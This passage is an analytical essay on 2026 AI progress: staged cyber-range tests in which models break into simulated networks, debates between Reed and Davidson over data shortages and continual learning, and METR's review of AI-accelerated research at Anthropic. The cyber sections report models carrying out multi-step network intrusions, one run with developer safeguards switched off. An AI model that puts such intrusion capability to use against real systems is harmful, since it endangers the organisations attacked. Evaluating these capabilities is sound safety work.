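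The average number of completed steps rose less dramatically, from 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, to 22. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step and that any failure ends the attempt. It then finishes all 32 steps with probability *p*³²:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

Real attempts are less simple because a model can often retry a failed step. But the calculation shows how steady improvement on single steps can look like a sudden ability to carry out whole attacks.

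The institute has since reported success on harder networks:

| Network | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *The Last Ones* | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts | Weak defences, nobody defending the network, no penalty for setting off alarms |
| *Cooling Tower*, which includes industrial equipment | Mythos Preview failed at first, then finished 3 of 10 attempts in later tests | Also a simulated network without active defenders |
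| *Zero Energy*, the institute's hardest | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run | Stronger defences and no deliberately planted weakness, but nobody defending the network |

The *Zero Energy* results come from the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

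In less than eight months, AI went from sometimes beating a weakly defended network to reliably beating a well-defended one. None of these tests included security staff who notice and respond to intruders, so they are weaker evidence about attacks on a company that monitors its systems. Staff who adapt to an attacker would also be harder to simulate than a fixed network.

### Three models compared with a trend

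The trend in hacking is better measured than the trend in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

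This is good evidence of a break in the trend, though not a huge one. At the earlier pace, AI would have reached the same level around November. The gain also appeared before the model could have learned much from outside users. An early internal version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April was much stronger.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to help organisations search their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily inspected piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools.

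*Claude Mythos #3* attributes the model's general progress to its size. It argues that Mythos was on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break in the trend. If so, the jump came from scaling up compute, and a developer could produce another only with enough chips for a still larger model or with some other source of improvement.

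In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the steady upward trend on its internal index of AI capability. Its explanation was similar, crediting more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt. The index is Google's own, so this gain is hard to compare in size with the seven months for Mythos Preview. Both cases still count against the view that progress before release has to be smooth. They also suggest that a jump can have an ordinary cause, such as a company spending more than usual.

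### Computer use is easy to check but harder to replay

Patel asks in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* why AI has improved more slowly at using a computer than at mathematics or coding. Computer use means looking at the screen, clicking and typing, as a person would. The result, such as whether an online order went through, is often as easy to check as in mathematics or coding.

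Patel answers that a task also has to be replayable. To train a model to write software, a developer can give a thousand copies of the model the same program with the same feature missing. If the developer sent a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would detect and block them. The developer could build imitations of Amazon, Gmail and Slack, but this has taken a lot of human work.

Replay also helps a model learn which of its actions mattered. Suppose a firm lowers its prices and changes its advertising in the same month, and sales rise. The firm cannot go back and change only the prices. If the month were a replayable task, a developer could run it a thousand times with each change alone and compare the results. Without replay, a model has to learn from a single history in which many things changed together, which requires much better sample efficiency than models have had in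 training.

On one leading test of computer use, AI has already caught up with people. The test, OSWorld, consists of tasks in ordinary desktop software. People scored 72.4% on it, and an early OpenAI agent scored 38.1%. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. The two versions are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is large.

OSWorld runs on virtual computers that researchers can reset after every attempt, so this result doesn't refute Patel. It shows that AI can learn to use computers well when tasks can be replayed, but it is weaker evidence about websites that change, block automated visitors or charge real money. Patel expects rapid progress once AI can write accurate imitations of common software, which would remove much of the need to practise on the originals.

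### Work that a developer cannot reset

The same remedy would be much harder to apply to some other work:

| Task | Can someone check the result? | Can a developer replay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes, usually quickly | Yes |
| Breaking into a simulated network | Yes, at once | Yes |
| Ordering from a shop's website | Yes, at once | Only on an imitation |
| Trading shares for a day | Yes, the same day | Only partly, since old prices do not react to new trades |
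| Winning a court case | Yes, perhaps after years | No |
| Building a business | Only after months or years | No |

AI companies hope that skills learned on tasks a model can practice repeatedly will transfer to tasks it can't. Patel imagines a model trained this way advising Lyndon Johnson on his 1948 campaign for the US Senate, or starting a rocket company in 2002 with $100 million. He considers it an open question whether enough practice would make this possible. Success in mathematics makes this more plausible, because a proof can require long plans and many corrections. But a mathematical problem doesn't change while the model works on it, whereas voters, competitors and judges respond to what the model does.

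Williams writes that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. In 2025, Narayanan named wedding planning as one of the real-world skills that would test the speed limit. The Riemann proof does not meet that test, but it shows that AI can develop an extremely valuable skill with little or no practice on customers' work.

Some mathematical work is hard to check automatically. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel agrees that AI has done best at tasks like finding counterexamples, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without these other abilities. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, which suggests a somewhat wider skill. In nearly all the famous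 cases, though, people had chosen the question long before.

Running a business involves both kinds of work. In a laboratory, an AI could practise writing the firm's software and keeping its accounts, and it might do both well from the first day. But it would have to wait to find out whether customers came back the following year.

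## May to September 2026: Is data from the world indispensable?

By spring 2026, AI was improving quickly at tasks that developers could replay. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, doubted that this would soon lead to much else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published on 7 May, Reed predicted that AI confined to a data centre would not learn to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a Fortune 500 company, even if it could do all AI research by itself. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expected isolated AI to keep improving at tests without getting much better at the work the tests were meant to represent.

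In September, Tom Davidson, by then at Forethought, answered objections of this kind. He agreed that data shortages would slow AI down, but he did not agree that they would prevent an intelligence explosion or delay its effects for long.

### Reed's argument

Reed reaches his conclusion from four premises:

1. Most skills take practice.
2. For most skills, AI companies do not have the data that a model would practise on.
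3. Better sample efficiency cannot fix this, because most of the data does not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data cannot fix it either.

If all four are true, AI will learn most kinds of work only through use across the economy, or in businesses that AI companies set up themselves.

Reed supports the first premise by pointing to how uneven AI's abilities are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when they were nowhere near able to work as lawyers, and they still lost at tic-tac-toe. Reed concludes that models get good at whatever they have a chance to practise. He also noted that Claude was not very good at the board game *Dominion*, although the internet is full of advice about it. The later results on *Earthborne Rangers* fit his premise, since models improved by playing. But they needed only ten games, so practice may be necessary without taking long.

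For the second premise, Reed asks how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make up for the missing data, and he thinks most other work lacks comparable data today. Code is an exception because the text is the work itself. People have written a great deal about negotiation, but they have rarely recorded what negotiators did at each step. Reed compares learning from such writing to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

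David Hugh-Jones had made a similar argument in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025), using the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people show in practice but cannot fully write down. Hugh-Jones did not know whether a lawyer's tacit skills would help an AI work as a doctor, or even whether a town planner's skills in Leeds would carry over to Bristol. People spend years specialising, so he expected AI to master fields one by one, even if it could reason and learn as well as a person.

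The third premise is true only where there is no data at all. A model that becomes a thousand times as sample-efficient can learn from 100 examples what used to take 100,000, but it still needs some examples. For much office work, firms already have them in emails, ledgers, contracts and recorded calls, which AI companies cannot see. Reed allows for this when he writes that the data does not exist in a form companies can readily use. But then part of the problem is access, which money might solve.

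One of Reed's two reasons for the fourth premise is that AI researchers could not tell whether a model had improved at a skill they could only simulate. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, yet the people who maintain that software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. A simulated test of how to win a presidential election would probably be much less reliable.

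His other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some information doesn't exist until people make choices. Nobody can look up how many customers will return to a restaurant that has not opened, and even a perfect simulator would lack the diners' preferences.

This is a good argument against expecting AI to run a superb restaurant on its first day. But human restaurateurs also lack this information when they open. An AI that started with equally good guesses and learned as quickly from its customers would do about as well as they do. Hayek's point therefore shows that AI needs some contact with the market, but not that it needs more than a person does.

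### Has progress come from better learning or better data?

Reed also doubts that sample efficiency will improve quickly, because he thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress came from better data. He cites Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, which argues that few purely algorithmic changes have had a massive effect in recent years. He also cites Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, which suggests that better data may account for most software progress and that a few changes that work best at large scale may account for much of the rest.

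Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a model and a public collection of text. They then trained models using different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text let a model reach the same score with 12 times less computing power, compared with only 3.7 times less when switching from the 2019 method to the 2025 method.

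The exact split is uncertain. Multiplying the two figures suggests a saving of about 44-fold from changing both, but the study measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The largest training runs in the study used about 10¹⁹ calculations, a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt expected developers to use soon. Patel and Han think that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from almost anything. They also point out that many design changes were valuable because they made larger training runs possible, which small runs cannot show.

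If the result holds for larger models, it supports Reed's doubts about sample efficiency. It does not support his conclusion about deployment, because most of the improved collections were selected from the same scrape of the web. Researchers got better at choosing text without deploying a model in a hospital. Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could also make this kind of progress by training small models on different selections and comparing them. Patel (2026) adds in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the people who improved the data were experts only in machine learning.

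This applies less well to the data developers now buy for reinforcement learning. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. The chief executive of Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments, told Transformer that the supply of human expertise severely limits this work. The company was making environments to train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, and the number of top specialists it could hire was limited.

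### The big world hypothesis

The big world hypothesis of Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed gives a more general reason to think that AI must keep learning after its release. In a talk summarised in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), from the Alberta AI institute Amii, Javed proposed that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore cannot store the best response to every situation, so it must use approximations and update them as its situation changes.

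On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton applied this to ordinary jobs. New employees become useful by learning about their own clients and colleagues, and nobody could have taught them all of it in advance. A model might know what people like on average, but it still has to find out what these clients and colleagues like.

In August 2026, Sutton called the industry's use of synthetic data a big mistake. "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds," he said, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ...*. He added that any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the world itself. The Next Web cites one study that found models get worse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output, and another that found they don't if developers keep the human data and add the synthetic data to it. Microsoft trained Phi-4 on about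 400 billion synthetic tokens. Synthetic data clearly works for some purposes, but mostly in areas such as mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. Sutton's objection is strongest for people and physical systems.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, stated the hypothesis mathematically. They treat an agent as a program running inside a larger computation that also makes up its world, so the agent is always smaller than the world, however much it grows. They score the agent on its ability to keep finding new, complex behaviour that it can learn to predict, and prove that its size limits its score. In this setting, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

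The proof does not show how much this matters in practice. The score rewards continued learning, so an agent that stops learning predictably does worse. An accounting system that stopped learning might do only slightly worse than it could, and its employer might not care.

The hypothesis also leaves open how long AI needs to spend learning. The world is much bigger than any person, yet people become useful in new jobs within months. Sutton expects AI to have an advantage over people because one system could pass on what it learns about the world to its copies. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build an agent that never stops learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they want to build a mind with a trillion adjustable weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The Next Web reports a schedule of five to ten years. If they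 succeed, AI would still have to learn on the job, but it might do so very quickly.

### Davidson's three shortages

Forethought separates three ways in which AI companies can lack data. They can have too little of a kind they already use (quantity), examples that are not good enough (quality), or no examples of some kind of work (coverage). Davidson then asks how much each shortage would matter in three phases of AI progress:

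| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI learns to do AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs | Also reduces those gains | Developers may need data on many separate research tasks |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious problem | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | Nobody has written about AI's new techniques |
| AI spreads through the economy | Not the main problem | Not the main problem | Missing for most jobs at first, but AI would learn them quickly |

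Davidson thinks that the need for data could significantly delay the first phase, so he and Reed disagree less about that phase than about the other two. Some research skills, such as good judgement about which experiments to run, have little training data.

Davidson expects less trouble with the quantity of data during an intelligence explosion, because better software lets a model reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. But some algorithms work better at larger scale. If progress in algorithms would be only half as fast without growth in training compute, the returns parameter *r* would also halve. For example, an *r* of 1.2 would become 0.6, and each doubling of software efficiency would take 1.59 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.89 times. Davidson concedes that this could well block an intelligence explosion, though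 he counts it as a shortage of computing power.

### Learning from work that no human has done

Current models know a lot about AI research because people have written a lot about it. They learn about the transformer from millions of tutorials, answers and programs, not just from the original paper. If AI invents something as important as the transformer, there will be no such body of writing to learn from. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI might match human researchers at today's methods, invent better ones, and then fall behind people again because it understood its own inventions poorly.

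AI could write a paper about each invention and add it to the training data, but one paper would not teach a model much. Today's models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever reads or hears. AI would have to either produce thousands of varied examples of the new technique, which takes computing power, or become able to learn it from fewer. Davidson thinks it could do both. Once models learned as efficiently as people, the tax would disappear.

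A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that this may get the order wrong. To keep good judgement in a field that changes every month, a researcher has to learn from few examples. If AI needs human-level sample efficiency before it can start an intelligence explosion, developers cannot rely on the explosion to produce it. Davidson expects AI to match human researchers before it reaches that efficiency, because it would be much faster and more numerous, and people could keep doing the parts of the work where data is scarce. This seems plausible for the beginning of an explosion, when human judgement would still be useful. It is less convincing for later stages, when AI has changed the field so much that human researchers no longer understand the field well either.

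Data quality has a similar problem. Today, a developer can improve training data by removing bad text or paying an expert for a better demonstration. Once AI is better than the experts, neither will be enough. AI would have to work out better examples for itself, perhaps by thinking for a long time about each one and then training a new model to reach the same answer quickly.

Developers can get past this ceiling when a computer can check the answers. In mathematics, for example, AI has proved theorems that no person could. A better company strategy is harder to recognise, and an AI could think about one for a month without getting any closer to knowing whether it would work. Davidson's reply to the quality problem therefore works well for AI research, where many results are measurable, but less well for the fields Reed has in mind.

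### Do learning methods transfer better than trained networks?

Davidson's answer to Reed depends mainly on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network that has learned chess is no use at Go, but AlphaZero's method could learn both. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. Davidson argues that AI could therefore develop an efficient learning method on digital tasks and then use it to learn real jobs.

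Sutton agrees that trained networks generalise badly. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that current training methods do nothing to make a network generalise well, and that when one does, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did.

There is also good evidence that learning methods can transfer between very different tasks. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues used one method with the same settings on more than 150 tasks. It did better than methods specialised for particular kinds of task and learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a learning rule that a computer developed through training in a few toy environments. The rule then worked on several complex Atari games.

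A more recent experiment, *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026), compared the two kinds of transfer directly. It had AI write short programs to predict an unknown quantity from a few measurements, and trained a neural network for the same purpose. The best program and the network did about equally well on the kinds of problem used to develop them. On new kinds of problem, the program's error rose from 0.540 to 0.601 and the network's rose from 0.538 to 0.632. The network needed about a hundred times as much training data to compete with a single program. But some other programs transferred badly, and the worst had an error of 0.676 on the new problems.

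Transfer also depends on the problems that researchers use to develop a method. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (Jackson, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that computer-discovered learning rules did worse in unfamiliar environments, and that choosing the practice problems more carefully reduced this drop in performance. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that algorithms invented by AI agents often did worse on data the agents had not seen. The researchers then tuned the agents' instructions on different numbers of tasks, and instructions tuned on a wider range worked better, even in areas of machine learning that the tuning had left out.

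These results support Davidson's distinction, but they also support Reed's main objection to it. Reed asks how anyone could develop a good method for continual learning without a varied set of real problems to test it on, such as evolution had. Davidson replies that digital tasks already vary enormously, and that AI companies can include some real ones. They could develop a method on coding and mathematics, test it on a fantasy game, accounting software and a badly designed government website, and keep changing it until it worked on all of them. They could also measure transfer to new tasks and aim to improve it, whereas evolution didn't select the brain for unfamiliar tasks such as string theory.

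Patel suggests other tests that would be hard to pass by accident. Researchers could measure how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or test whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Both tests measure general ability without requiring deployment.

However, Davidson's comparison with evolution runs in the wrong direction. Our ancestors learned in a world of rivals, injuries and incomplete information, and their descendants moved on to well-defined subjects such as mathematics. AI would have to move from well-defined tasks to messy ones. AlphaZero moved only from one game with exact rules to another. The transformer is a better example because it spread from text to robots, but it still needed data from robots to control them.

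A method can also transfer without being efficient. AlphaZero used the same method to learn Go and chess, but it took tens of millions of games of each. Davidson's argument requires a method that learns real jobs from about as few examples as a person needs. The experiments make it likely that an AI company could find a method that works far outside the tasks it was developed on. They are weaker evidence that the method would need so few examples in an office or a factory, and the only way to find out is to try it there. A few dozen workplaces might be enough, which is much less deployment than Reed expects.

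### What 300 years of recordings would leave out

Davidson's plan to have 1,000 people in each occupation record four months of work would indeed yield about 300 years of experience per occupation (1,000 × 4 ÷ 12 = 333). Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people, which is expensive but possible for the largest companies.

But 333 years of work by 1,000 people is different from a career that lasts 333 years. Each person would record only four months, and all of them would record the same four months. If events happen at random, the chance of capturing at least one example is as follows:

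| Event | Chance that the recordings include it |
|---|---|
| Happens to one worker about once in 100 years of work | 96% |
| Happens to one worker about once in 1,000 years of work | 28% |
| Affects the whole industry about once in ten years | 3% |

Recording more people helps with the first two. Ten times as many would raise the 28% to 96%. It doesn't help with a banking crisis or a pandemic, because either everyone recorded lives through it or no one does. Even if the recordings included a crisis, 1,000 people's experiences of it would be only one example of how a crisis unfolds.

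The recordings also lack outcomes that take a long time to appear. If a decision takes three months to show results, the recordings contain results only for decisions made in the first month. They contain almost no loan defaults if a bank's borrowers who default typically do so after two years. Davidson's estimate therefore works for jobs such as preparing invoices, where mistakes are soon discovered, and much less well for lending or hiring.

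AI companies could partly fill these gaps with old records. Banks know what happened to loans they made during earlier crises, and hospitals have years of patient files. These records usually contain less detail than video, and they may not give the reasons for a decision. They also show only the results of the choices people made, so if a bank refused a loan, nobody knows whether the customer would have repaid it.

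Sutton has another way to deal with slow outcomes. Patel asked him about founding a company, which might bring a reward only after ten years. Sutton answered that a value function can estimate the chance of success along the way. If winning the first big customer raises the estimate from 5% to 8%, the AI can immediately treat the increase as a reward. People keep working towards distant goals in the same way. But the estimates have to be accurate, and the best evidence for them is the known outcomes of many companies. The method can therefore speed up learning in familiar kinds of business, but it would be less reliable for a kind that nobody has tried.

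Watching people work also differs from doing the work, because the recordings would show people's mistakes and an AI might make different ones. Transformer reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson assumes an AI that learns much better and could use messy data as people do. But even human apprentices usually have to try the job themselves before employers trust them with it.

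### Would progress still accelerate?

Davidson argues that the paradigm tax and the shortage of superhuman examples would slow AI progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one more month to reach superintelligence. If the two problems make every step 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

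This is correct if the delay is proportional to the length of each step. A wait for feedback from the world is different, because it does not get shorter as AI gets faster. In this hypothetical example, each step would take half as long as the one before if there were no shortage of data. All times are in months:

| Step | No delay | Every step 50% longer | Three-month wait in every step |
|---|---|---|---|
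| 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 3.13 |
| Total | 7.9 | 11.8 | 25.9 |

With the proportional delay, the whole sequence takes at most 12 months, however many steps it has. With the fixed wait, no step can take less than three months, so the acceleration fades. If developers could do the computing for a step while they waited, each step would take as long as the longer of the two. The six steps would then take 19 months, but each step would still take at least three months.

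The total time depends mostly on how many consecutive steps have to wait for outside feedback. It is about 11 months if only the last of the six steps depends on such feedback, and almost seven years if all six do and each wait lasts a year. AI research may need few such waits, since developers can test most ideas on their own computers. Davidson's conclusion is therefore reasonable for AI research, but less secure for skills such as running a company, where each attempt may take a year or more to judge.

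Even without a fixed wait, Davidson's argument depends on the handicap staying about the same from one step to the next. He gives a good reason to expect this: every new technique arrives without a library of human writing about it. But the handicap could grow if later inventions were harder to explain, or if better work were harder to check. In his example, the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, so the handicap would have to quadruple to cancel the acceleration. With an *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so growth of about 12% per doubling would be enough. The argument is therefore strong only if progress would otherwise accelerate sharply.

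### Why firms might withhold their data

A firm's advantage over its competitors may come from its records. If it lets an AI company train on them, its competitors can soon buy a system that contains the firm's knowledge. Davidson considers firms' possible refusal to share their data a bigger uncertainty than the time needed to collect it.

He expects money to overcome most refusals. If AI trained on a firm's data would be valuable across the whole economy, the AI company could pay the firm more than it ever expected to earn, perhaps in the AI company's own shares. But a firm might still hold out, even when a deal would benefit everyone. Forethought gives the example of three firms that make bread, butter and cheese and each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry will earn $9. If only two sell, it will earn $5, but the third firm will control the last scarce ingredient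 and collect $4 of that. The two sellers would then have at most $1 between them, less than the $2 they earned before. If all three sell and share the $9 equally, each gets $3, so each would rather be the one that holds out for $4. They therefore need to agree to sell together, which they may fail to do.

Davidson is not sure how realistic this is. It requires each firm's data to be hard to replace, but many firms do similar work. An AI company that cannot buy one accountancy practice's records can approach another. Holding out should work better for a firm such as TSMC, because few rivals know as much about making advanced chips.

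A firm could instead let an AI company train a version of a model that only the firm can use. The firm would keep its advantage, and Davidson expects such deals to be common. But learning would be slower because nobody would pool the data. If the 333 years of experience came equally from 100 firms, each firm's model would get a little over three years. This might be plenty for an AI that learned as well as a person, but nearly useless for one that needed millions of examples.

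Employees may also refuse to help train their replacements, and firms may not trust an AI company to keep its promises. Davidson thinks privacy law is a smaller obstacle, because firms already share sensitive data with cloud providers and could do the training on their own computers. In competitive industries, he expects resistance to collapse once one firm adopts AI and starts to undercut the others. Competitive pressure would be weaker in public hospitals, schools and government departments, which do not usually go out of business when they fall behind.

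### How much delay, and what it would mean for policy

Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year after the explosion. Transformer reports that Reed expects many small obstacles to lengthen the takeoff by several years, and that other sceptics think the necessary breakthroughs could take five years, 20 years or longer.

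Reed and Davidson are closer than they first appear. If an explosion would take a year without data problems, doubling that time and adding a year for AI to learn other jobs gives three years, which is near the lower end of what Reed seems to expect. Both figures are judgements, not measurements of how much real experience a new learning method needs. The fixed waits make Davidson's added year look too short for work with slow results, though it could be about right for work a firm can check the same week.

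Reed thinks it would be great news if AI had to learn through slow and expensive deployment. He concludes that governments and researchers may be making a mistake by focusing more on internal deployment and automated AI research, and he would rather they considered who controls valuable data. Ukraine already uses its battlefield data as bargaining power, and Reed thinks Europe could do the same with its scientific and industrial records. He also wants people to decide whether AI companies should be allowed to take over whole industries to learn from them.

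The advice about data is useful even if Davidson is right, since AI companies would need the same records sooner. The advice about internal deployment is much less convincing. Reed makes an exception for coding, and AI also learned to break into company networks before its developers released it. A government that watched only how AI spread through the economy would have missed that. It could watch for both, because an AI company planning to automate a new industry would probably have to buy records from many firms or pay thousands of people to wear cameras, and either would be hard to keep secret.

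## September to November 2026: Automating AI research inside laboratories

An AI laboratory is a real workplace for AI research, so a model deployed there can learn from real-world use before any customer has used it. People who expect a fast takeoff also think automated research would find better ways for AI to learn, which would shorten the time it needs to learn in every other workplace.

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at how much AI was speeding up research inside a leading laboratory.

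### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October. It published its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

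METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Measurement | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
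|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its models may be the better guide.

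Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made this explanation less likely. The distinction matters for takeoff speed because a company that makes a single seven-month jump stays seven months ahead of the old trend, while one that doubles its pace gains another year on that trend every year.

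METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If overall progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

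People were still essential because AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the share due to AI. METR wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even that evidence was not decisive.

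Bot Mutiny reports two other reasons for caution. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that member's work.

Whether the figure was above or below two mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has made progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI was contributing much. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

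METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The speed-up may therefore have reached an important level months before the public heard about it.

### How much faster are the researchers working?

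If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra had joined METR by then but did not work on the assessment.

1. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If growth in compute has not sped up, software has to provide the whole gain. Suppose that each provided half of earlier progress. Software must then improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
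2. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. To keep up the new pace for several months, researchers would need a still larger speed-up, perhaps about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold speed-up. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because people in large teams have to coordinate and often wait for one another.

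The answer depends heavily on which of METR's figures is right. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to three of them, assuming that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software provided half of earlier progress:

| Overall pace | Pace from AI's contribution alone | Required pace of software progress | Required speed of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.7× |
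| 1.9× | 1.7× | 2.4× | 6× |
| 2.8× | 2.4× | 3.9× | 15× |

A twofold range in overall progress corresponds to a more than fivefold range in the speed of research work. Cotra's tenfold figure is plausible, but the measurements are also compatible with a much smaller one.

Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, based an estimate on the amount of code instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Some colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

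To see why the proviso matters, suppose that research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by all other work. Eight times as much code then raises output 2.8-fold. But if agents need twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles.

### The companies' own figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

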